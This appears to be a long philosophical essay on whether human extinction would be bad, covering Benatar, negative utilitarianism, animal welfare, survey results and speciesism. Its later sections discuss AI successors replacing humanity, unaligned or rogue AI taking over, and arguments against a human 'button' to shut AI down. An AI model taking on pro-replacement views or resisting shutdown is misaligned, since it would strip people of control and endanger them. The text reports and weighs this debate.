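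Jonathan Knutzen has developed the idea that extinction would leave important business unfinished. Humanity has begun projects that take many generations, such as working out a complete theory of the universe, and it would be a pity to stop partway. This is a separate argument only if finishing matters apart from the pleasure or use that anyone would get from the result. If unfinished physics is the reason to go on, completing it would remove that reason, and a project without an end, such as making art, can't be completed however long humanity survives.

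Another argument, which Ord has set out, appeals to humanity's cosmic significance. If we are alone in the universe, humans may be the only beings that will ever choose something because it is right. Nobody knows whether we are alone. Even if we are, it isn't clear that being rare makes us valuable, since we may also be the only beings that will ever choose something because it is cruel. The argument also implies that our extinction would matter less if astronomers found a flourishing civilisation elsewhere, which some of its supporters will readily accept.

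None of these arguments quantifies the loss. A person can believe that the end of science and music would be a real loss beyond the deaths, and still think it smaller than the loss of a billion lives. Parfit's claim that the last 1 per cent matters *far* more is easiest to defend with something like the total view.

### Benatar's asymmetry

Pro-extinctionists think the empty world would be better than this one. Benatar's argument, the most discussed, starts with a single person and asks whether it is better for her to exist or never to exist. He fills in four cells:

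| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar thinks that when a person never exists, the absence of her pain is good even though nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of her pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is there to miss it. On his view, existence therefore has a disadvantage compared with never existing, and no advantage. He concludes that anyone whose life contains any pain would have been better off never existing, and that it would be better if there were no more people.

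He supports the cells with beliefs that most people hold. We feel sorry for people who suffer on a distant island, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited one. He also compares someone who often falls ill but recovers fast with someone who never falls ill. The ability to recover fast is good for the first person, but the second is no worse off without it.

Many critics attack the right-hand column. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, it is hard to see why the absence of pleasure can't be bad when nobody exists to miss it. Mogensen instead accepts the values Benatar puts in the cells but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because Benatar too assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad.

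Benatar's own verdicts seem to count against that assumption. He says that a life with a mild buzz of pleasure worth 1 in each half, and no pain, is neither better nor worse than never existing. A life with great happiness worth 5 in one half and mild suffering worth −1 in the other seems clearly better than that life, so it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever better for someone to accept some pain at one time for greater happiness at another.

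Benatar's other argument, which doesn't rely on the four cells, is that most lives are much worse than the people living them believe. He thinks we misjudge our lives because we remember the good parts more readily, get used to bad conditions and compare ourselves with others who are no better off. In one large international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84 per cent of people described themselves as very happy or quite happy. Benatar would say that they are mistaken.

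People may well be too optimistic about their own lives, but that would show only that their lives are less good than they think, and they could still be good. If a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, her considered view of it is hard to dismiss.

### Suffering that no happiness could make up for

According to negative utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the least suffering, and happiness cannot offset suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone it killed would have suffered at least a little if they had lived, so negative utilitarianism seems to imply that using it would be an improvement. Strictly, the argument works only if the weapon kills every creature that can suffer, because killing only humans might increase or decrease the total amount of suffering.

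Few philosophers now accept the view, but many share the thought behind it, that suffering is especially urgent. Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a splendid city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, leads many readers to the same thought. Some of the citizens walk away, and people who hope they would do the same may believe that some suffering is so deep that no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for it. This belief is called lexical threshold negative utilitarianism.

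In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Mogensen explained how two more ordinary beliefs lead to it:

1. Adding good lives to the world makes it worse if enough slightly bad lives come with them, however good the good lives are.
2. Some number of lives of constant torture would be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

Suppose both beliefs are true. By the first, adding any population of wonderful lives makes the world worse if enough slightly bad lives are added with it. By the second, adding the tortured lives instead would be even worse. So, given some more technical assumptions, adding the tortured lives makes the world worse no matter how many wonderful lives come with them. If humanity lasts long enough, some people will probably have lives that terrible, in which case it would be better if humanity ended soon.

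A person who wants to resist the argument can reject either belief, but both are hard to give up. Rejecting the second means accepting that enough lives containing nothing but an occasional irritating buzz would be worse than a population in constant agony. One could also set the threshold at suffering so severe that nobody will ever experience it. This avoids the conclusion against humanity but looks arbitrary, and the threshold would have to be extreme, given what torturers have already done to people.

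Even negative utilitarians don't usually work towards extinction. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, explains that they worry far more about futures in which somebody deliberately causes suffering on a cosmic scale. They regard the difference between an ordinary future and an empty one as small by comparison.

### The harm to other animals

Doubts about whether human survival is good more often come from how humans treat animals. Paul Taylor wrote in 1981 that the rest of the living world would probably greet our extinction with a hearty "Good riddance!", and Todd May argued in 2018 that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be good. Both have in mind an extinction that leaves other species alive, as a pandemic might.

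Farmed and wild animals raise different problems. If farmed chickens have lives not worth living, human extinction would help by ending their breeding. The complaint about wild animals is that humans crowd them out, and some studies found that vertebrate populations fell by more than a fifth on average over about forty years. That is a loss of welfare only if the missing animals would have had good lives. Many wild animals die young of hunger, disease or predators, and some writers think that suffering predominates in nature. If they are right, someone who adds up welfare has to count the decline in wild populations in humanity's favour. Mogensen doesn't think the evidence settles the matter.

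If most wild animals instead have slightly good lives, choosing between a smaller number of flourishing humans and a huge number of these animals resembles the choice in the repugnant conclusion. People who find that conclusion unacceptable can prefer the humans. On critical-level views, if the critical level is high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, most wild animals' lives probably fall below it, and the world would be better without them.

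Rejecting the repugnant conclusion may also help answer the objection that humanity's survival means more suffering for farmed animals. Suppose that some number of wonderful lives is better than any number of slightly good ones, and that enough slightly good lives can make up for any number of slightly bad ones. Then enough wonderful lives could make up for any number of slightly bad ones. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, and if those chickens' lives were only just not worth living, the best human lives might justify humanity's survival. Some people who have studied the farms think the birds' lives are wretched, while the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk deny that they are bad at all. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mogensen warned listeners to distrust this line of thought because its conclusion is so convenient for humans.

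He still suspects that extinction would be very bad, though he thinks the arguments should make people somewhat less sure of it. One reason is that the treatment of animals could change. Humanity came to reject slavery almost everywhere, fairly suddenly in historical terms, and something similar could happen to factory farming. Another reason is that concern for animals would support, at most, voluntary extinction, since an asteroid would kill wild animals as well as humans, and a hostile AI very likely would too. Because extinction can't be undone, people who are unsure also have reason to wait.

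His reply to the case from animals relies partly on his expectation of moral progress. Someone who expects factory farming to spread, perhaps to other planets, could accept everything he says about population ethics and still think the world would be better off without us, because they disagree with him about what people will do.

### What people judge when someone asks them

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make it more believable that the survivors could recover. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which gap was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the gap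 between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Some participants saw one of four other versions. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences, including the chance of recovery. In the fourth, they were told that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only participants who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

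| Sample | Basic version | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251 people) | 23 | 44 | 47 | 50 | 77 |
| US public (855) | 19 | 35 | 29 | 39 | 67 |
| Oxford students (196) | 37 | not asked | not asked | not asked | 77 |
| People whose top cause was reducing existential risk (71) | 86 | not asked | not asked | not asked | 95 |

Parfit guessed correctly that most people would disagree with him. Only 50 of the 213 British participants who answered the basic version shared his view. Schubert and colleagues think that most people focus on the victims and don't consider the long term unless prompted. The zebra results fit this explanation, since people presumably feel less for zebras than for humans. The sterility results fit it less well, because in the American sample the difference from the basic version could have been due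 to chance.

The promise of a very good future had the largest effect, which suggests that many people care about what extinction would prevent. But only that version stated that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so some participants may have been reacting to the lost culture and not to the lost happiness. The experiment can't separate the influence of the total view from that of the arguments about science and art.

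The answers range from 23 to 77 per cent depending on the wording, so they are weak evidence for any theory about the value of the future. An equivalence theorist can say that the basic version shows what people really believe and that the other versions influence their answers. Parfit's supporters can reply that people given the basic version forget things that matter. Participants who did better on a test of resisting a tempting wrong answer were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which slightly favours Parfit's supporters. But careful people can make the same mistake as each other, and a poll can't settle whether it is a loss if a happy life is never lived. The same team separately asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, and the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

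In that survey, 78 per cent said that human extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found a somewhat lower share when they offered "neither good nor bad" as an answer. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66 and 70 per cent said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and 21 to 27 per cent said neither. The researchers didn't repeat the three-outcome comparison, so their results confirm that most people think extinction is bad but not that most disagree with Parfit.

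Most participants had pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, so an equivalence theorist could have given the same answer as a further-loss theorist. Two other results point towards the further-loss view. People tended to call extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering, and the loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly. Yet when Americans ranked eight issues by the priority society should give them, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

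## Whether technological successors could make up for the loss of humanity

Suppose humanity dies out and artificial minds take its place. Someone who regrets human extinction only because of the happiness it prevents would then have less to regret, and nothing to regret if the artificial minds' lives go better than ours would have. For this reason, a few philosophers and some influential technologists think humanity should welcome its replacement.

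### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that we should arrange our own extinction once we can create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours. He relies on four premises:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. Such beings could fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics.
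2. We will find it fairly easy to leave out our own worst traits, such as cruelty, prejudice and bodies that wear out, so their lives could go much better than ours.
3. Resources are finite, and the land and energy that keep humans alive could support better artificial lives.
4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if it costs us comparatively little, even if this changes who those future beings are.

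Nobody would have to kill or die for humanity to step aside. People would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company, as in Case 3. Shiller claims only that stepping aside would be the good and decent thing for our species to do. He leaves open whether we would be obliged to do it, and he allows that people may have a right to have human children anyway.

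Shiller mostly assumes that artificial minds are possible, but he sketches a reason to think so. Engineers could build a brain out of artificial neurons that work like real ones. It would behave like a person, and we would be under some pressure to think it had experiences too. This argument applies to copies of brains, but a company that wants cheap drivers or researchers has no reason to copy a brain. Even if people could make the minds Shiller describes, machines of a quite different kind might replace humanity.

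He blames our vices on evolution, which shaped our ancestors to survive rather than to be happy. A designer could aim directly at happiness. But successors would keep changing after their designers were gone. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) warn in *Human Extinction and AI* that robots competing for scarce energy could become aggressive.

Some people object that a life without weaknesses would be shallow. Shiller agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but replies that designers could give successors such obstacles, even a gambling problem or a neurotic love life. It would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery, and people don't teach children to be bad with money so that they will value solvency more later. Shiller is less convincing on the alternative of improving humans. He expects building new beings to be easier than repairing old ones, but this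 engineering forecast could easily be wrong.

Shiller's premise about resources isn't enough to justify extinction. Suppose the Earth has 100 plots of land, and a plot yields one unit of welfare if humans use it and two if artificial beings do. An all-human world contains 100 units and an all-artificial world contains 200. If humans keep a single plot, the total is 1 + 2 × 99 = 199. So most of the gain comes from shrinking humanity, and removing the last humans adds only about half of one per cent. Shiller partly accepts this. In reply to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, he says we could keep a few small human communities, which would avoid extinction, though many people would hate that outcome too.

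The premise about improving future lives is the main moral claim in the argument. Shiller defends it by comparing it with the more widely accepted principle that we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain to ourselves. Suppose a generation burns coal to get rich and leaves behind a hot planet. The policy also changes who meets whom, and so who is born. The people who later suffer from the heat would never have existed without the policy, so if their lives are worth living, it hasn't made them worse off. Nearly everyone still thinks the policy was wrong. We must therefore have some reason to care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. And if no particular future people are fixed in advance, "making the future worse" can only mean choosing the worse future over the better one. Shiller finds it hard to see why that would be wrong if we had no reason to choose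 the better one.

He adds that nearly every large policy does some good and some harm in the far future. If only the harm counted, we could hardly justify doing anything.

Someone could reply that we owe later generations the means to live decently, not the best possible lives. The coal-burners violate that duty, while parents who have ordinary human children don't. But if that were all we owed them, we would have much less reason to make the future better than decent, for example by curing diseases that people already live with fairly well.

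Shiller's principle is harder to accept because a sacrifice can be large and still count as "comparatively little" if the benefit is enormous. If the successors would enjoy a million years of utopia, almost any sacrifice by one generation would be small by comparison, including giving up every grandchild that anyone had hoped for. Shiller wants an extinction that people could go through in relative comfort, but his principle alone doesn't guarantee one.

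He finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all the other animals on Earth, because wild animals live desperate lives. Many readers will not want to go that far. He admits that people may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he thinks it is reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine was conscious. But he warns that anyone who relies on that doubt has not answered the moral question, and may have to if the science improves.

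### Descent, cosmic evolution and moral superiority

Other people welcome successors for reasons largely unrelated to Shiller's. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that, according to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, few AI researchers want humans to get out of the way, but those few hold very influential positions.

Some thinkers see AIs as our descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth but that they would be our children. The economist Robin Hanson argues that our biological descendants will also have values we would find strange or hateful, so we need a reason to dread this more when the descendants are artificial. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, also compares AIs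 to children, asking whether a parent would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing.

People who appeal to descent don't have to show that AIs would have better lives than humans, since a parent can be proud of a child who is no better than she is. But being descended from humans would not by itself give AIs lives that can go well. A music box that plays its maker's tune after her death has inherited something from her, but it can't enjoy the tune. Hanson's comparison of artificial descendants to our great-grandchildren assumes that both have lives that can go well, which is certain only of the great-grandchildren. Parents don't want Sutton's button, but they do expect the police to stop an adult child who tries to kill them.

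Others appeal to cosmic evolution. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Google co-founder Larry Page arguing at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Effective accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, hold a similar view. Their founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describes the movement as a "meta-religion" that has faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, according to Vox. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes one of the movement's websites, where they profess "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

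Page needed an argument to get from "natural" to "desirable", because they are different claims. Evolution produced tapeworms, and if it tended to produce more and more of them, we would have no reason to help it along. Tegmark's scheme divides life into three kinds: organisms that can redesign little of their bodies or behaviour; humans, who can redesign what they think; and machines, which could redesign everything about themselves. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to believe in replacement, still finds this scheme hard to fault. The scheme may well be right about what machines could do, but it doesn't show whether a world full of them would be good.

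Sutton is more careful here. He notes that most species go extinct, and says it would be "OK" for humans to go too if we were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Whether we are depends on what makes a universe good, which we can't learn from cosmic history.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, does try to answer this question. He organised the New York symposium on the "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. His main requirements are that it be conscious and that it keep expanding "potentia", his word for roughly the range of powers and kinds of value that living things can have. Shapiro says that, as far as he can tell, the word means "the spark of life". At the symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it.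 If AI could carry the flame much further and feel kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

Humanity could create successors without dying out, so Faggella also needs to show that humans would hinder them. This is difficult for him, as it is for Shiller, because a small human population would take up very little of a galaxy.

"Moral superiority" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A being might have a better life than ours, or it might behave better than we do. Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they have hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want humans to fight back. If the aliens mean to kill us, Alexander says, they aren't as superior as they think. So a successor that took the world by force would fail one test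 of worthiness, however blissful its life was. The example doesn't count against successors that we invite, and Alexander says he would be most willing to accept those. The dispute about speciesism concerns whether siding with humans against the fleet is mere prejudice.

### Musk's "bootloader" post

These arguments reached a much larger audience in October 2026. Musk had sided with humanity in the quarrel with Page, and in 2014 he had hoped that humans were not just a boot loader. By April 2025 he was writing that humanity "increasingly appears" to be one, as Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* recounts. After a long podcast interview early in 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer seemed very worried about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.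 The 5 October post then described spreading superintelligence to the stars as "a great success condition" for a biological bootloader.

Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) gave the harshest reading of Musk's post, that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples us on its way across the universe. The magazine asked Musk's company xAI whether this was company policy and got no immediate response. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and said that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. According to Torres, Dean Ball, who works for xAI's rival OpenAI, understood Musk to be saying that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, presenting the post as a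 new version of Musk's old warning and Musk as still worried about AI safety.

The post doesn't settle the matter. Musk wrote "a" success condition, which leaves room for others, and he didn't mention what happens to humans. A boot loader stays on the computer after doing its job, but it does nothing more until the next restart. That fits humans who die out and the comfortable, powerless humans he had forecast in July equally well. It seems to offer nothing to someone who wants humans to go on deciding things. The critics seem right that his hopes have changed since 2014, but if they say he wants people dead, they have gone beyond the evidence.

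The debate soon extended to futures in which humans survive under AI rule. Ball gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. The published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, gives his own views and not necessarily the company's. It describes a belief that human primacy will end, which people in the industry mostly whisper or leave unsaid. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that someone who builds AI at a large laboratory told Teslo he expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule us permanently. He didn't prefer this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied favouring anything of the kind and called handing government to AI "a terrible idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

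People in this dispute often classify each other too quickly. A person can be relaxed about human extinction without favouring it, as Alexander seems to be, but Torres counts him as a pro-extinctionist. In the future that Alexander described hopefully in 2024, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. He doesn't seem to mind much which happens.

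### What a successor would need

Alexander contrasts that hopeful story with one in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. This AI feels nothing, makes no art, and does science only when it helps make paperclips. He expects something between the two stories, and whether he would call it a catastrophe depends on which features it shares with each.

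**Consciousness.** Alexander thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe. This would not be a concern if any mind clever enough to outcompete us had to be conscious, but that may not be so. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how competition could lead to an advanced society with no conscious beings in it, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". Minds that hand over their tasks to specialised, unconscious programs would outcompete minds that don't, and eventually no conscious mind might remain.

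AI researchers take the possibility of machine experience seriously. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults. Both groups were asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The table gives their median answers.

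| | In 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

The respondents disagreed a great deal. The researchers' mean answer for "never" was 29 per cent, almost three times their median. These are also forecasts that at least one such system will exist, a much weaker claim than that our successors will be conscious. A laboratory might build one machine that feels while billions of unfeeling machines take over the economy. Most of the researchers didn't think an AI would need subjective experience to match humans at any of the tasks on the survey's list, including being a judge or a therapist. If they are right, competition won't guarantee conscious successors.

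We might also be unable to tell whether an AI has experiences. Both groups gave a median chance of 60 per cent that people would recognise them if it did. One proposed test is to ask a machine about reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies, on the theory that only a conscious being would readily grasp such ideas. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that advanced language models could easily pass it.

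**Individuality.** Alexander would accept AIs more readily if they were clearly many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of the same model already run at once, but he doubts that a crowd of copies would be more like a nation than a hive mind. Friendship, love and justice all require more than one individual. Applying the total view also requires counting individuals, and if a million copies have the same happy thought at the same moment, that could count as a million units of happiness or as one.

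**Curiosity and art.** An AI with almost any goal would study physics because physics is useful, but it would have no such reason to write music. Alexander suspects that human music is a by-product of how our brains happen to work, and that much art comes from showing off to each other, so optimising only for some other goal could remove both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argues in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human ones. He thinks our values have many parts, and that leaving out one can ruin the rest. For example, a mind with all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience available and repeat it for ever.

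That point is persuasive for minds picked at random from all possible minds, but companies train AIs on an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson would say this makes them our heirs in a way that a paperclip maker isn't. Yudkowsky could answer that a system can learn to talk about boredom without ever being bored. They disagree about how much a successor must inherit from us for its future to be worth anything, and about how much training passes on. Neither can test his view yet because no such successor exists.

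In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered unaligned AIs, meaning those that don't want what their makers want. He separated the question of whether such an AI deserves our concern from the question of whether we should be glad for it to take charge of the future. A machine in constant pain deserves concern, but its pain gives us no reason to put it in charge. Whether an AI would be a good successor depends more on what it would do with everything it controlled, including how it would treat other beings. Christiano was more hopeful about minds like those of a civilisation that had evolved elsewhere, which might have been willing to hand the future to us if our places had been reversed. He thought the question deserved study partly because a good successor might be easier to build than an AI that shares our aims.

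Alexander expects that, by default, we will not secure all these qualities by merging with machines. He compares merging to implanting swords in people's arms, which surgeons could have done but had reason not to do. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. He thinks any similar period in which merged minds are the best will probably end before merging becomes possible.

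### Robots as heirs in an emergency

Lavazza and Vilaça think the disappearance of humans would be a loss for the universe, and they propose artificial successors as a kind of insurance against it. They don't want to replace anyone. If a warming climate or an incurable virus were slowly making the Earth uninhabitable, humanoid robots could study particular people and learn to imitate them, as a robot learns to imitate a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. The robots would take on a person's memories, tastes and affections, and an algorithm would help decide which human traits to pass on.

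Such robots probably wouldn't be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of what extinction would destroy. The robots could act kindly, even at a cost to themselves, and they might one day restart biological life or speed up its evolution until beings like us existed again. The two philosophers conclude that the robots would have a new kind of value, somewhere between that of a tool and that of a being that matters for its own sake.

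Erler replies in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that unconscious successors would preserve very little. He thinks few of us would choose extra years of life as a sort of sleepwalker, even if we could learn everything there is to know or finish a great novel, if we would never be aware of it and nobody else would ever read the book. He also imagines a world in which it is hard to find much value: machines like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any person, all push their fields to new heights while no conscious being notices.

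Someone who thinks that knowledge or achievement is good in itself could still reject Erler's objection, and he admits that their view is coherent. But the sleepwalker in his example gets all the achievements and still seems to get a bad deal, so achievement probably depends on experience for most of its value. His objection doesn't apply to the hope that robots could restart life, because the value would then belong to the creatures who came later, and the robots would matter as a means of bringing them about.

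Erler also doubts that the insurance would work if AI caused the disaster. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might hold off a rogue AI. Erler replies that if we had friendly machines that strong, we could use them to protect ourselves. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI might be a tolerable successor, since humans had made and taught it. Erler thinks this unlikely, because the usual story involves an unconscious tool that pursues a badly specified goal, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly. He is much more favourable to the plan if the robots would be conscious.

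### When replacement would break even

Someone who holds the total view can turn these doubts into a sum. Let 1 stand for the welfare of all the humans who would live later if humanity carried on. Let $q$ be the probability that the successors have welfare at all, and let $v$ be what their future is worth, compared with ours, if they do. If they have none, their future is worth 0. The expected value of replacement is then

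$$q \times v + (1 - q) \times 0 = qv,$$

and replacement wins only if $qv$ is greater than 1. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the successors have welfare, their future has to be more than five times as good as ours. At 50 per cent, it has to be more than twice as good.

Two things are missing. The change might harm people who are alive at the time, so let $h$ be the size of that harm. And beings that can flourish can also suffer. Let $q$ now be the chance that their future is good on balance, $s$ the chance that it is bad on balance, and $u$ how bad it would then be. Replacement wins only if

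$$qv - su - h > 1.$$

Sagan's estimate makes the human future about 156,000 times as large as what everyone now alive would lose by being killed. So even if the successors kill everyone, $h$ is only about 0.000006, and at $q = 0.2$ their future has to be worth 5.00003 instead of 5. On the total view, it hardly matters whether they arrive peacefully. Many people will see this as a good reason not to rely on the total view alone. If humanity would last only about five more centuries, as in the calculation based on a one-in-six risk per century, $h$ rises to 0.128 and makes a noticeable difference.

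| Chance of a good future ($q$) | Chance of a bad one ($s$) | How bad ($u$) | Harm in the transition ($h$) | $v$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | – | 0.128 | 5.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.128 | 10.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.128 | 3.04 |

An enthusiast may reply that $v$ could be in the millions, because machines could live in places that humans can't and get far more out of each unit of energy. A chance of one in a thousand would then be more than enough. But humans who owned such machines could settle the galaxy too, which would make the human future larger as well. And whatever multiplies the successors' happiness would also multiply their suffering if things went badly. If a vast bad future is as likely as an equally vast good one, the two cancel out however large they are.

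Lavazza and Vilaça's robots are easier to justify because they would arrive only if humanity were finished anyway, so they should be compared with no future at all (0) instead of with our own future (1). A one-in-five chance of a future half as good as ours is worth 0.1, which is far too little to justify replacing anyone but might still be worth pursuing in such an emergency.

The sum also assumes that the choice is now or never. Suppose that $q$ is 0.2 and $v$ is 10, with no harm and no risk of suffering. Replacing humanity now has an expected value of 2, compared with 1 for keeping humanity. But if people could first find out whether the successors had welfare, and step aside only if they did, the expected value would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Waiting would be better unless the delay lost more than four-fifths of the value of the human future. It would help only if a reliable test existed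 and humans could still refuse after learning the result.

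## Whether humans may favour their own kind

If the successors turn out to be conscious, kind and happier than humans have ever been, someone who still wants a human future can no longer say that it would contain better lives. She just prefers humans, and she has to decide whether that preference is legitimate or a prejudice, like a racist's preference for people of his own colour.

### The charge of speciesism

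The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer took the word "speciesism" from Richard Ryder and used it in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. According to *Science and Speciesism*, he defined it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He started from Jeremy Bentham's rule that each counts for one and none for more than one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

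1. If two beings have an equal interest, such as an interest in avoiding the same pain, we need a relevant difference between them to count one interest for more.
2. Species is a biological fact, like race or sex, and isn't a relevant difference in itself.
3. The traits that people cite instead, such as speech, don't mark off all humans from all other animals. Babies can't talk either.
4. So we should count equal interests equally, whatever the species.

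Cora Diamond, a critic of this approach, restates the third step in *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978). She says Singer and the philosopher Tom Regan think that if we treat animals differently because they can't speak, we are committed to treating humans who can't speak the way we treat animals.

Singer thinks it is more serious to kill a being that is self-aware, rational and able to run its own life. That usually favours humans over mice, but successors might have more of each of these traits than we do, and the same reasoning could then favour them over us.

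One utilitarian argues that people who govern AI shouldn't make the survival of the human species their first aim. He agrees that it would be a devastating tragedy if AI killed eight billion people. But he thinks future AIs will probably have moral status, and that it is arbitrary to count them for less because they run on silicon or because training produced them instead of natural selection. If they went on to build a great civilisation, the loss would be terrible but not astronomical. He therefore objects to accepting almost any sacrifice for a slightly lower risk of extinction. By his estimate, delaying medical advances by ten years could lead to the deaths of around a billion people alive today.

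That estimate looks too high. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million die in ten years, even if AI would have ended death altogether. One can also agree with him about silicon and still want to go slowly, because people may be able to influence what the successors are like. He replies that people might not use the extra time well.

A person can oppose replacement without being speciesist in Singer's sense. Successors who don't exist yet have no interests to disregard. Someone with a person-affecting view can refuse to create them because that would harm people who exist, and she would refuse just as firmly to replace today's humans with happier humans. Anyone unsure of her motives can ask whether she would object to that as well, and if she would, her objection isn't only about species.

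### Williams on the human point of view

In *The Human Prejudice*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams answers Singer by arguing that humans are important to *us*, and we are the ones asking what is important. Critics assume that anyone who puts humans first must think humans are important to the universe. Williams replies that the universe has no point of view, so nothing can be important or unimportant to it. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first checking how rational or self-aware each of them is.

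Williams then asks why self-awareness should matter if being human doesn't. One answer is that we value self-awareness, but we value human beings too. Another is that self-awareness is simply better, which brings back the idea that the universe favours us. Utilitarians often appeal instead to an impartial observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks anyone who took in all that suffering for even a few seconds would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet.

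Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against the complaint by Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu that he attacks a straw man. The complaint seems fair to me when applied to the annihilation argument, because an observer who takes in all the suffering would presumably take in all the happiness too.

 Williams's main point survives it, though, since concern for suffering is itself a human attitude and doesn't come from the universe.

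Williams also denies that siding with humans works like racism. Few racists thought that "he's black" was enough of a reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. People who say "she's a human being" usually have no further reason to give and don't seem to need one. Savulescu objects that a racist could also treat race as reason enough. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that a fact about us can be deeply rooted even if it might have been otherwise. That is a reasonable reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's objection, because a racist's loyalty to his race may be deeply rooted too.

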